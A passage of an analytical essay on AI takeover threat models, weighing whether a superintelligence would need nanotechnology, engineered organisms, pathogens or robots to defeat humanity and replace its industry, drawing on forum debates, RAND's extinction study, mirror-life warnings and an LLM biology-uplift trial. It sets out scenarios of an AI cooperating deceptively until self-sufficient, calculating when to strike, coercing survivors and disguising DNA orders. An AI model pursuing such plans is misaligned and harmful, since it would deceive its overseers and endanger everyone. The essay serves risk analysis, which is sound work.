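Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that if the machine is made of a less stiff material, its parts drift and any step may fail, so it needs a system for repair and recycling. It ends up looking a lot like a cell, and it isn't necessarily any easier to design.

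titotal's answer to the million superintelligences was about experiments. An AI trying to build nanotechnology in secret could employ people in a laboratory, who would work at human speed and wouldn't finish within a few years. Or it could build an automated laboratory, but people would have to build that first, which would probably take more than a few years too. Kokotajlo replied that people would only be the AI's hands, with the AI doing the thinking, and that with an obedient nation of helpers it might have a specialised laboratory in less than a year, or else a couple of years. titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate, and asked whether nobody in this obedient nation would tip anyone off.

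Kokotajlo had already said that he wasn't assuming secrecy, and that hiding the work would probably make it significantly harder. This matters more than the percentages, because a superintelligence with a nation at its disposal has gone a long way towards taking over before it has built any nanomachines. Kokotajlo defended the claim that a powerful AI could develop nanotechnology quickly with a great deal of human help, whereas the AI in *AGI Ruin* needs only one person with a beaker.

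On LessWrong, a critic objected that titotal's evidence had little bearing on superintelligence. The critic said that an argument about what a mind much better than ours could not do should come from physics, for instance by showing that the necessary bonds take more energy than a machine of that size could store. Another reader defended titotal's approach, arguing that the problems people have run into are the only solid data anyone has, while the problems an AI would face are hypothetical.

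A different commenter tried to estimate what pure thought could achieve. The commenter imagined ten thousand of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years. The team could use only as much computing power as an AI might plausibly have, and could run essentially no interesting experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of working out how to build nanotechnology, which is high for a team with no laboratory but still makes failure more likely than success. The commenter also considered the question fairly unimportant, because weaker AIs would have made humanity obsolete before any AI that capable existed.

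### An argument from energy

Another commenter on LessWrong did try an argument from physics. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes energy, and Yudkowsky's bacteria get theirs from sunlight. The commenter estimated that the atmosphere holds about $10^{20}$ moles of carbon dioxide (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules), that each mole takes about 390 kilojoules to turn into diamond, and that the Earth receives about $10^{17}$ watts from the sun. The commenter concluded that converting even 1% of the atmosphere would take thousands of years.

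These numbers don't give that answer. The time needed is the energy divided by the power:

$$t = \frac{10^{20} \times 3.9 \times 10^{5}\ \text{J}}{10^{17}\ \text{W}} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{8}\ \text{s}$$

That is about twelve years for all of the gas and about six weeks for 1% of it. A commenter in the thread noticed the mistake and, by rounding more generously, got roughly thirty years for all of the gas, but still ruled out a quick solar-powered catastrophe.

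The starting figure is also wrong. The whole atmosphere contains a little under $2 \times 10^{20}$ moles of gas, nearly all of it nitrogen and oxygen. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of it, or roughly $7 \times 10^{16}$ moles. With that figure,

$$t = \frac{7 \times 10^{16} \times 3.9 \times 10^{5}\ \text{J}}{10^{17}\ \text{W}} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{5}\ \text{s}$$

which is about three days. Converting 1% would take about three quarters of an hour, and would yield roughly a tonne of diamond for every person alive, far more than a weapon would need.

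No real machines could catch all the sunlight that reaches the planet and waste none of it. If they managed 1%, roughly what plants achieve, the three days would become about ten months. The total is also a poor guide to how fast a small population could grow, since the first machines would catch only the light that falls on them. Making a solid diamond cube a thousandth of a millimetre across from carbon dioxide takes about a ten-millionth of a joule. In average daylight, counting the nights, one face of the cube would collect that much energy in about ten minutes if it wasted nothing, an hour and a half at 10% efficiency, or sixteen hours at 1%. The machines would therefore need to be very efficient to double every hour, but not to double every day.

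Sunlight doesn't rule out the diamondoid bacteria, so the thread's best attempt at a firm physical limit fails. The case against them therefore has to rest on chemistry and engineering, as bhauth's and titotal's arguments do. The lack of a firm limit isn't evidence that anyone could build them.

### The quarrel over "static cling"

On 8 November 2023 Yudkowsky commented on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. He broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply and said he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid", because it made people panic about the lack of known ways to build diamond lattices atom by atom. He now preferred the term "covalently bonded" bacteria.

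This annoyed titotal even more. In December, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* (2023) pointed out that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. A protein begins as a long chain joined by covalent bonds. The chain then folds, and weaker forces hold the folds in place, sometimes along with a few covalent cross-links. Covalent bonds have strengths of hundreds of kilojoules per mole. Hydrogen bonds, which hold many of the folds in place, have strengths of around ten, and van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between any neighbouring molecules, have strengths of about four at most.

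For more than fifteen years, Yudkowsky had said that van der Waals forces, which he often compared to static cling, hold proteins together, and he often added that covalent bonds do not. titotal thought this was false and worried that it would put off the readers who knew some chemistry.

titotal also questioned whether stronger bonds would make better machines. An enzyme can hold a molecule lightly, help it to react and let it go. The simulated germanium tool had trouble precisely because it couldn't let go of its carbon.

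Yudkowsky answered on 6 December that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints. A frame of steel beams joined with sticky tape has the strength of the tape. He wanted ordinary people to see that flesh is weaker than diamond for a mechanical reason, and that no law of nature requires living things to be soft in order to heal and reproduce. He attributed the weak joints to evolution working in small steps, an argument that he and Soares repeated in 2025.

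Yudkowsky conceded that the individual bonds in the mineral part of bone are as strong as those in diamond, so bone's weakness comes more from irregularities and fault lines. titotal agreed that a machine with only covalent bonds could be stronger than a protein and survive heat that would unravel one, and suggested wording that would make Yudkowsky's point without the error. titotal also revised the post after an organic chemist objected to how it counted bonds, since a long row of weak bonds can be stronger than a single covalent strand. The same chemist said that Yudkowsky was right about how some proteins keep their shape, but that load-bearing proteins, such as collagen and keratin, have covalent strands running their whole length. A protein engineer in the thread thought "static cling" was factually wrong but a pretty good analogy for how proteins behave.

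bhauth then wrote a reply to Yudkowsky, *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023). Much of it is about strength. A large piece of material usually breaks because cracks spread through it, long before its bonds reach their theoretical limit. bhauth cites strips of artificial diamond film that broke at between 230 and 410 megapascals, and says that large diamonds are not necessarily stronger than good wood of the same weight when pulled. A commenter answered that nanotechnology could arrange a material's fine structure to stop cracks, as evolution has done in spider silk, and that the strength of the bonds would then matter after all.

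Another commenter under bhauth's reply called the discussion of strength a tangent. It was mostly irrelevant to takeover, because people can already make very strong materials without being able to kill everybody with them.

bhauth's explanation of why no animal has diamond bones does matter. Yudkowsky had suggested that enzymes could perhaps make diamond if a few mutations had happened to occur at the same time. bhauth replied that the obstacle is chemical. Bone mineral forms from ions that dissolve in water, which proteins can carry to where the body needs them. Adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive intermediates that enzymes can't stabilise. People produce these intermediates only under extreme conditions in large equipment.

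One reader who knew chemistry well wasn't convinced at first, because enzymes join carbon atoms all the time, such as when they make fats. bhauth answered that enzymes rely on helpful groups of atoms next to the new bond, and that it is especially hard to attach a fourth neighbour to a carbon atom that already has three, as diamond requires. The reader accepted this and agreed that it would be very hard with enzymes, though a few routes might be possible, each with its own problems.

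If that's right, it is a problem for the step from protein to diamondoid in Yudkowsky's story. His AI would need intermediate stages, each requiring its own design work and probably some failed experiments, or it could settle for a material that organisms can already handle. Diatoms, a kind of algae, build shells of silica, and a commenter on titotal's first post joked that they might already count as diamondoid microbes under the Collaboration's loose definition.

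### What the evidence reached

Nearly everything that titotal and bhauth found concerns the first part of the takeover lag, $t_0$, the wait for a first working machine. They gave good reasons to think $t_0$ is long for diamondoid machines, and perhaps infinite. Their reasons were weaker for self-copying machines in general, since titotal was as sure as Kokotajlo that something better than bacteria is possible. The energy calculation concerns the doubling time $T$, and once corrected it doesn't help the sceptics. Both sides were still guessing how long $t_0$ would be for a superintelligence.

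None of this shows whether an AI could take over by other means, and titotal said the post wasn't meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. Readers disagreed about whether it should still count against the wider case. Some compared it to hearing that a saboteur is aboard a ship and then learning that the boilers won't explode, while one thought nanotechnology was essential to the version of the story in which everyone dies without warning. Jessica Wen, a reader who had studied materials science, asked for the same kind of technical investigation of the other ways AI could cause doom very soon. She said she'd be surprised if nanotechnology were the only one that ran into practical engineering problems.

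## Why would killing people not be enough?

An AI without nanotechnology might still be able to start a plague, but it would then need a way to keep power stations running without people. This is the best reason to think that Yudkowsky's argument depends on nanotechnology or something very like it.

*AGI Ruin* describes everybody falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued that if this happened in a society like ours, the AI would probably not survive either. Data centres get their electricity from a grid that people run and repair. AI Impacts estimates that the chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Each stage depends on a few firms, and the stages are spread around the world. Much of the engineers' knowledge is unwritten and learned through apprenticeship,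 so other organisations have found it hard to copy.

An AI that means to kill everyone and carry on therefore has to both defeat people and replace their industry. In Yudkowsky's version, the same kind of replicator could do both, first by killing people and then by building power plants and computers. Without replicators, the AI needs two technologies, and its chance of getting both is no higher than its chance of getting the harder one. If it had a 90% chance of making a deadly enough pathogen and a 20% chance of running an industrial economy without people, its chance of doing both would be at most 20%.

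Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, found a similar requirement in 2025 when they studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable reported their conclusion that in all three cases the AI would need to have extinction as a goal, have access to key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to operate without human maintainers. According to ConsumerAffairs, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer thought the plan would fail if any of the four were missing. Even an AI indifferent to its own future would need to operate without maintainers, because a pandemic would probably leave isolated groups alive and the AI would have to keep running to kill them.

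Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines the second job precisely. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, imagines that every human suddenly dies. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could then keep copying itself indefinitely, using whatever chips, robots, mines and power plants it had. This is stricter than industrial self-sufficiency, which requires only that the AI can maintain and replace what it already has. No AI meets either standard today. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought AI would more likely than not meet her standard within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

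### Yudkowsky on pandemics, algae and robots

During the argument over static cling in late 2023, a commenter suggested that Yudkowsky talk about viruses instead of the strength of materials. The commenter had found that people took the danger seriously when told that an AI could produce one new pandemic after another. The commenter thought that describing ten a month would probably convince people, and that producing them would require little beyond existing biology.

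Yudkowsky replied that pandemics "aren't a locally valid substitute step" in his own larger argument, because a superintelligence needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on. He didn't deny that an AI could cause a pandemic, but argued that the next step, in which the AI carries on alone, wouldn't follow.

The substitute Yudkowsky had in mind was algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight and which a superintelligence might take over and redesign. The redesigned algae would then have to build enough computing hardware to run the AI after everyone had died. He allowed that it might be possible, and even better, to make his case without any technology beyond biology. But he worried that people would imagine a Hollywood film in which humanity beats the disease and hunts down the AI's hidden lair, when he wanted them to understand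 that they would just fall over dead.

Other people in the thread tried to repair the pandemic story by adding a way for the AI to keep running afterwards. One had been telling sceptics about an AI that releases a disease and controls the only medicine that holds it off. To stay alive, a small, chosen workforce would have to maintain the AI's hardware and start building it a new industry while everyone else died. The commenter had tried this story on fewer than ten people, but it seemed to strike them as less like science fiction than nanotechnology did. The commenter who had first suggested pandemics added other options. The AI could persuade people to build data centres with their own power supplies, or wait for them to do so. It could also let robots become common and then seize them with a cyberattack, or recruit accomplices.

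A third participant proposed the simplest combination, in which several engineered pandemics a month would kill people and a somewhat better AI would use conventional robots to keep the machines running. Yudkowsky called the part about robots false, saying that a moderately intelligent AI with the robots of the day couldn't rebuild a collapsed world economy, though one well-directed algal cell could.

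The participant answered that the AI wouldn't need the world economy, most of which exists to feed, house, transport and entertain people. It would only need to keep its computers running until it had a self-sustaining cycle of production, and it might run at reduced power in the meantime. The participant admitted not knowing how quickly data centre hardware wears out, how many good chips exist, or how hard it is to keep a power plant running.

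Yudkowsky then said he rather expected that a superintelligence could rebuild with existing robots after killing people. He had denied this only for a moderately intelligent AI. The participant took his reply as agreement and thought an AI a few generations beyond those of 2023 might be capable enough to do it. If so, an AI might have reason to kill people long before it could build anything like Drexler's machines.

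This reply makes nanotechnology much less important to the argument. If a superintelligence could rebuild with ordinary robots, then a pandemic and those robots could replace the step after all. Only a less capable AI would need algae, and that AI is also the least likely to be able to redesign them. But Yudkowsky didn't explain in the thread what the extra intelligence would achieve. It could improve the planning and find clever repairs, but it couldn't increase the number of robots that existed on the day everyone died. A few thousand clumsy robots would be a poor start however well the AI directed them.

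### Does needing people make an AI cooperate?

Some critics accept that an AI would need people and conclude that it would treat them well. One of them, writing on LessWrong about the same point of *AGI Ruin*, argued that people outmatch an AI in the physical world as thoroughly as it outmatches them in the digital one. A microscopic machine is too small to do a superintelligence's thinking, so the first nanofactory would need a link to the AI, and the stranger with the beaker would presumably have to connect it. The AI would then have to secretly replace the people who run its computers and the power grid. Nuclear war would destroy the AI's own hardware, and a super-smallpox would leave it with nobody to do physical work.

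The critic thought people were the obvious workforce for an AI. They will work for money or for a cause, and the more useful an AI is to them, the more data centres and power plants they will build for it. Even an AI that wanted independence could get it openly, for instance by helping people put self-copying factories on the Moon or Mars. Building an industry in secret would take years, and in that time other AIs would appear, some of which might defend people.

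*The AI Apocalypse Myth*, another LessWrong post, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that people can live without AI, but an AI can't last without people to supply its electricity, so only a suicidal AI would wipe them out.

Replies to both posts made much the same objection, that an AI might cooperate only for as long as it had to. One commenter imagined an AI of unknown origin that offers blueprints for robust self-copying machines, supposedly for terraforming Mars. A friendly AI and a hostile one could send the same message, and both would cooperate, but the hostile one would check at every step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop. In a reply to *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, the AI persuades people to build a general-purpose robot, uses it to maintain the computers and power supply, has the robots build a factory for more robots, and kills everyone once it can do without them.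 The same reply argues that being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment, since people depend on animals and keep enormous numbers of them as livestock.

The objection does defeat any claim that an AI's need for people would keep them safe permanently. That need gives the AI a reason to cooperate now, but its cooperation may help automate the work it needs people to do. The AI would not have to push very hard for this. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper.

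The critics have a stronger argument about timing. An AI that had to wait for mines, factories and robots couldn't kill everyone next week, and people would have more time to notice that something was wrong. AI Impacts adds that testing whether an AI can make its own semiconductors or run its own grid would be far easier to detect than deception about its goals. There is less reason to hope that other AIs will protect people. As the commenter with the Mars example said, having ten hostile AIs doesn't give us a friendly one, so somebody would still have to build an AI that didn't want to betray us.

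### An AI that doesn't wait

The two-jobs argument assumes that the AI cares what happens after it wins. AI Impacts defends this assumption by arguing that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, while one without such goals has much less reason to seize resources or kill anybody. That seems right when killing is a means to something else, as in the usual argument. But AI Impacts also notes that some people murder others and then themselves. An AI built or instructed to do as much damage as possible could likewise stop after the first job. It might cause human extinction, but this wouldn't count as a takeover by the usual definition because the AI wouldn't control the future.

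An AI could also care about survival but overestimate its own abilities. It has never run a chip factory in a world without people, but it might think it could, and being wrong about that wouldn't make anyone safer.

Even a well-informed AI might strike before it was ready. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that the AI needn't own a chip factory on the day it strikes. It need only be confident of getting one later, and it has to weigh that against the risk that people shut it down or build a rival while it waits. Let $q$ be its chance of rebuilding in time if it strikes now, and $r$ the chance that somebody stops or overtakes it while it becomes self-sufficient. If it would be sure to survive once self-sufficient, waiting is better when

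$$1 - r > q$$

If $q$ is 30% and $r$ is 20%, the AI does far better by waiting, which gives it an 80% chance of success. If $r$ rises to 80%, waiting gives it only a 20% chance, so it does better by striking now. An AI that expects a more powerful rival within months might therefore take a gamble that would be foolish for an AI with no competitors.

The size of $q$ depends on how long existing equipment would last. In a separate exchange, one commenter thought that the power grid would collapse within days and that robots would stop working within weeks or months. Another replied by describing an AI about as clever as John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots would scavenge more chips and panels from houses and data centres, build more robots from spare parts and repair one another. Solar panels can work for thirty years, and the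 commenter thought that carefully kept chips could last for decades, much longer than the five to seven years that AI Impacts allows. The first commenter hadn't realised that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

Slowness is a much smaller problem for the AI once everybody is dead. Each extra year before the strike gives people more time to respond, but afterwards the AI has as long as its equipment lasts. Fast copying therefore matters less after the strike than Yudkowsky's examples suggest, but only if the strike kills everyone, because survivors would have decades to smash solar panels.

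The AI might also keep some people alive. In the interview with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She asked whether better automation could reduce that to thousands, with robots doing most of the physical work and people doing the tasks that are hard to automate. A takeover could then plausibly rely on a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors. Lee doubted that thousands would be enough. He said that even if machines did 99% of a job, someone would have to do the rest on site, such as at a particular mine in Chile. A workforce scattered across the world would be much harder to intimidate or protect from a plague than one living next to a data centre.

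The AI could also take control without killing anyone for the time being. In its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that there would be "no hurry" after people had lost control, since the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. The AI wouldn't need to replace human industry before this kind of takeover, because people would go on running the power plants under its orders, so the takeover wouldn't depend on nanotechnology. But the AI would have to control a very large number of people rather than kill them, and it would depend on their continuing to obey.

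### Could engineered organisms do both jobs?

Yudkowsky's algae are the most direct challenge to the idea that only nanotechnology can do both jobs. They avoid most of the objections to diamondoid machines, because living cells already collect sunlight, take in raw materials and copy themselves, and nobody has to place carbon atoms on diamond. They could also grow quickly. If engineered algae doubled once a day, one gram would become a million tonnes in about forty days, though in open water they would usually run short of nutrients such as nitrogen and iron long before that.

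The difficulty is getting them to build something useful. An alga builds more algae, but to replace human industry, its descendants would have to make computers, or tissue that could do the same work, and connect them so that the AI could run on them. Living things can grow powerful computers, since brains are an example. The commenter who imagined the scavenging robots argued that it must therefore be possible to grow brain-like devices in vats, with robots to tend them and little more than plants and oxygen as raw materials.

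Nobody knows how to redesign the developmental process that produces a brain, and an AI made for silicon chips would have to turn itself into something that ran on tissue. Energy wouldn't be an obstacle. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and sunlight averages roughly 200 watts per square metre over day and night, so algae that captured 1% of it would need about ten square metres to power one brain. Another participant in the logistics exchange thought that advanced synthetic biology was much more likely to work than Drexler's machines, but doubted that it offered an easy way to make huge numbers of substitutes for chips.

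Other possibilities lie between algae and diamondoid machines. Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She thought it hard to put a very low upper limit on the probability of this, and that it might come before a self-sufficient robot industry. Lee didn't rule it out, but thought it might need a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

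Yudkowsky's argument requires something small that copies itself from common materials and can also make other things on instruction. Diamondoid nanotechnology would qualify, but so would engineered organisms. An ordinary pathogen wouldn't, because it makes only copies of itself, and neither would a chip factory, because it can't copy itself. If an AI couldn't build anything of this kind, it could still take over, but it would have to use existing machines, keep people working, or spend years building up an industry that people could see.

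The table compares what each route could do if it worked, whatever the odds of that.

| Route | Could it defeat people? | Could it replace their industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondoid nanotechnology | Yes | Yes, with the same kind of machine |
| Engineered organisms that can build things | Yes, if some of them were also weapons | Yes, if they could make computers that run the AI |
| Pathogens alone | Perhaps, though isolated groups might survive | No |
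| Pathogens and existing robots | Perhaps, with the robots used against survivors | Disputed; Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence could manage it |
| Pathogens and a spared workforce | Most people, with the rest under coercion | Only in part, since the AI would still need the workers |
| A robot industry built with human help | Perhaps, if the AI controlled the robots | Yes, but after years of visible construction |
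| Control through people, without mass killing | Yes, if enough of them obeyed | No, but it wouldn't have to while people kept working |

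## Could engineered pathogens take nanotechnology's place?

An engineered pathogen could be used to defeat people but not to run power stations, so it could fill only half of nanotechnology's role. A pandemic might kill billions and still leave governments and armies able to fight back. It might kill or disable so many people that nobody could organise resistance, even with plenty of survivors. Or it might kill everyone. An AI that wanted control would need resistance to collapse but wouldn't need extinction, though the best-known analysis is about extinction.

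### How many people would be left

If a disease killed 99% of the world's eight billion people, 80 million would survive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND considers a disease that kills 99.99%, which would leave more than 800,000 people. He thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99994% of people to leave only 5,000.

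Making a disease deadlier doesn't close the gap by itself. Suppose it infects a share $a$ of a population of $N$ and kills a share $c$ of the people it infects. The number of survivors is

$$S = N(1 - ac)$$

If a pathogen infects 99% of the world's 8 billion people and kills 99% of those it infects, about 159 million people survive. If it kills everyone it infects but misses 1% of people, 80 million survive. Extinction therefore depends mostly on reaching the people who are hardest to reach, who by then would be hiding. Yudkowsky's airborne bacteria could get to them, but an ordinary epidemic usually needs a chain of infected people to reach them.

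Whether the survivors could organise resistance depends on where they are as well as how many there are. If the 80 million were scattered evenly, a city of a million would have ten thousand people left, probably too few to keep its hospitals and power supply going. But isolation protects whole communities, so island countries that closed their ports in time might come through with their governments, farms and armies intact.

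### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. None of their three scenarios involved nanotechnology, so their work is a fair test of the argument without its most famous example.

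Nuclear war came out as the weakest threat. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. People are too spread out to target directly. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

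The team was more worried about someone deliberately heating the climate. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the researchers called this "a true extinction threat" that might falsify their hypothesis, though it was unclear to them how AI would help cause it. An AI would have to organise chemical production on that scale and hide both the gas and its purpose. This would be slow, but it would need only existing chemistry.

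Pathogens fell in between. Vermeer's article calls them a plausible extinction threat and says that people or an AI could probably design a combination of diseases that was nearly 100% lethal and spread around the world. The difficulty, again, is that some communities would isolate themselves. The report itself is more cautious. As quoted by The Sociable, it says the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

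The researchers also noted that an attacker could combine several threats, so a pandemic wouldn't have to kill everyone by itself. Survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction might follow even if the attack left a viable population.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. A commenter replied that even a superhuman AI has a limited set of tools, and that critics should name a strategy RAND had missed. That request is reasonable, but RAND's results already partly meet it, since three people with no superhuman help found one method they thought could kill everyone and another they couldn't rule out.

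A pathogen alone is a poor replacement for nanotechnology in supporting the claim that AI could kill everyone, because something else, such as robots or loyal human helpers, would have to go after the survivors.

### Control takes fewer deaths

The Observatory's larger complaint was that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. By its count, the bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.013% of the Netherlands' population of nine million, and the country then surrendered. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people.

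The comparison shows that killing everyone and ruling everyone are very different tasks, but the figure is too low to use as an estimate. It leaves out the people killed in the fighting before the bombing. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that was already in their country, could bomb another city the next day, and was ready to govern. A pandemic on its own has none of these features. Nobody can surrender to it, and it would go on killing people who were willing to obey.

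Disease has helped conquerors before, but mostly those who were already present. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the kingdoms survived it. Smallpox helped bring down the Aztec empire, where Spanish soldiers and their local allies could take advantage of it. By analogy, a pandemic could be very useful to an AI that already had robots, institutions or many people acting for it, but an AI that had only a laboratory would still have no way to govern the survivors.

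An AI that still needed people to keep its electricity on would also do better with a smaller attack or a credible threat. But a threat works only if people believe that the AI can carry it out and that obeying will spare them, and by making one the AI would reveal to everyone that they had an enemy.

### Mirror-image bacteria

A mirror bacterium would have much more in common with Yudkowsky's bacteria than an ordinary disease does. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life because too many molecules would have to flip at the same time.

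In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. The group of 38 included researchers who had held this as a long-term goal, and most of the group had doubted that the danger was serious. They reasoned that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed by many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. It could therefore spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

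A mirror bacterium would come close to meeting bhauth's strict definition of a nanobot without any diamondoid. Nobody would have to invent a new kind of machinery for it, because in isolation it would work exactly as its ordinary counterpart does. It could also be harder to escape than a pandemic. If mirror bacteria lived permanently in soil and water, people who had avoided every infected person could still be exposed repeatedly.

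That would weaken RAND's main reason for thinking some people would survive, but it wouldn't produce Yudkowsky's scenario. Mirror bacteria would spread at the pace of an ecological invasion, and people in shelters with filtered air and stored food could survive for some time.

How dangerous mirror bacteria would be is also quite uncertain. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept this as a possible disadvantage but think the bacteria could find enough nutrients that have no handedness, including inside animals. A news item from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one critic's view that the warning should have said more about how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe harmful, and the many drugs that might work. *Microbial Primer*, a scholarly introduction to the subject, acknowledges many uncertainties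 and proposes ways to study the risk without building mirror bacteria, but still concludes that effective countermeasures look unlikely.

Scientists disagree less about whether mirror life would be bad. John Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" it would be, though he co-wrote the warning himself. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* repeats his remark.

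Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, thinks it is further off. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he calls such organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science". But the United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts.

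These estimates, like titotal's guess of at least sixty years for nanofactories, are for human science, and we can't infer much from them about how long a superintelligence would need. It would still have to get a great deal of laboratory work done. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the biological route to a dangerous new kind of self-copying organism is shorter than the diamondoid one, and the scientists closest to the work think it possible. The claim that nobody can build diamondoid bacteria is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

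### How much language models helped novices in 2025

An AI without robots would need people to do its laboratory work, like the stranger with the beaker in Yudkowsky's story. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on tasks that together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with all AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample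 had come from.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This result is too uncertain to show whether the models helped or hurt, because it is consistent with their multiplying the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without the models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted much higher rates than the trial produced. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So it is decent evidence that the work was harder for novices than experts had expected, but it can't show that the models made no difference.

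There are signs that the language models made some difference. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with language models succeeded. On one task, growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis because the completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned in advance.

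Participants became less confident that the models were helping as the study went on, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The researchers suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. The models also answered some technical questions incorrectly, and a novice may not be able to recognize the errors.

This is some evidence against the scenario of the stranger with the beaker, because good instructions from an AI don't make an untrained person reliable at lab work. It isn't strong evidence, because a superintelligence could choose an easy procedure or hire professionals who didn't know what they were working on. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which both make the real task harder.

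The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because the tools will improve and people will get better at using them. More importantly for the takeover argument, the novices were trying to reproduce something specialists already know how to make. A takeover by pathogen would probably require the AI to design something new, and the trial didn't test whether any model could do that.

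### Would defences keep up?

Defences will improve as well, and AI could help people develop them. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew lessons from RAND exercises about the arrival of human-level AI, one of which involved a virus. The capabilities they propose for the US government include better biological surveillance and early warning. Vermeer also recommends better pandemic surveillance, which would be worth having whether or not AI is a threat.

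If an AI could release one new disease after another, it would overcome some defences more easily than others. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, and somebody has to develop it, test it and make billions of doses. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year, which was remarkably fast, but millions of people had died by then. Against a series of new diseases, vaccines would always be late. Air filters and isolation would hold up better because they work against diseases that nobody has seen before, but they have to be in place early, and people in isolation need food, water and power.

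The same defences are much more effective against extinction than against takeover. To prevent extinction, it could be enough to protect a few thousand people in well-supplied shelters, provided that nothing came looking for them. But an AI that wanted control could leave the shelters alone. To keep governments working, a society would have to protect the people who run its power stations, hospitals, farms, police and armies. If, for illustration, they make up 5% of the world's population, 400 million people would have to be protected while they kept going to work.

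Adamala and colleagues think countermeasures against mirror bacteria could give some local protection but couldn't stop the spread, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. They recommend prevention instead, by not permitting research aimed at creating the bacteria. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have confirmed that they won't fund such research. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Screening would also hinder the AI in *AGI Ruin*, which starts by emailing DNA sequences to a supplier. An AI could try to disguise its orders or find a careless firm, but somebody could notice each attempt.

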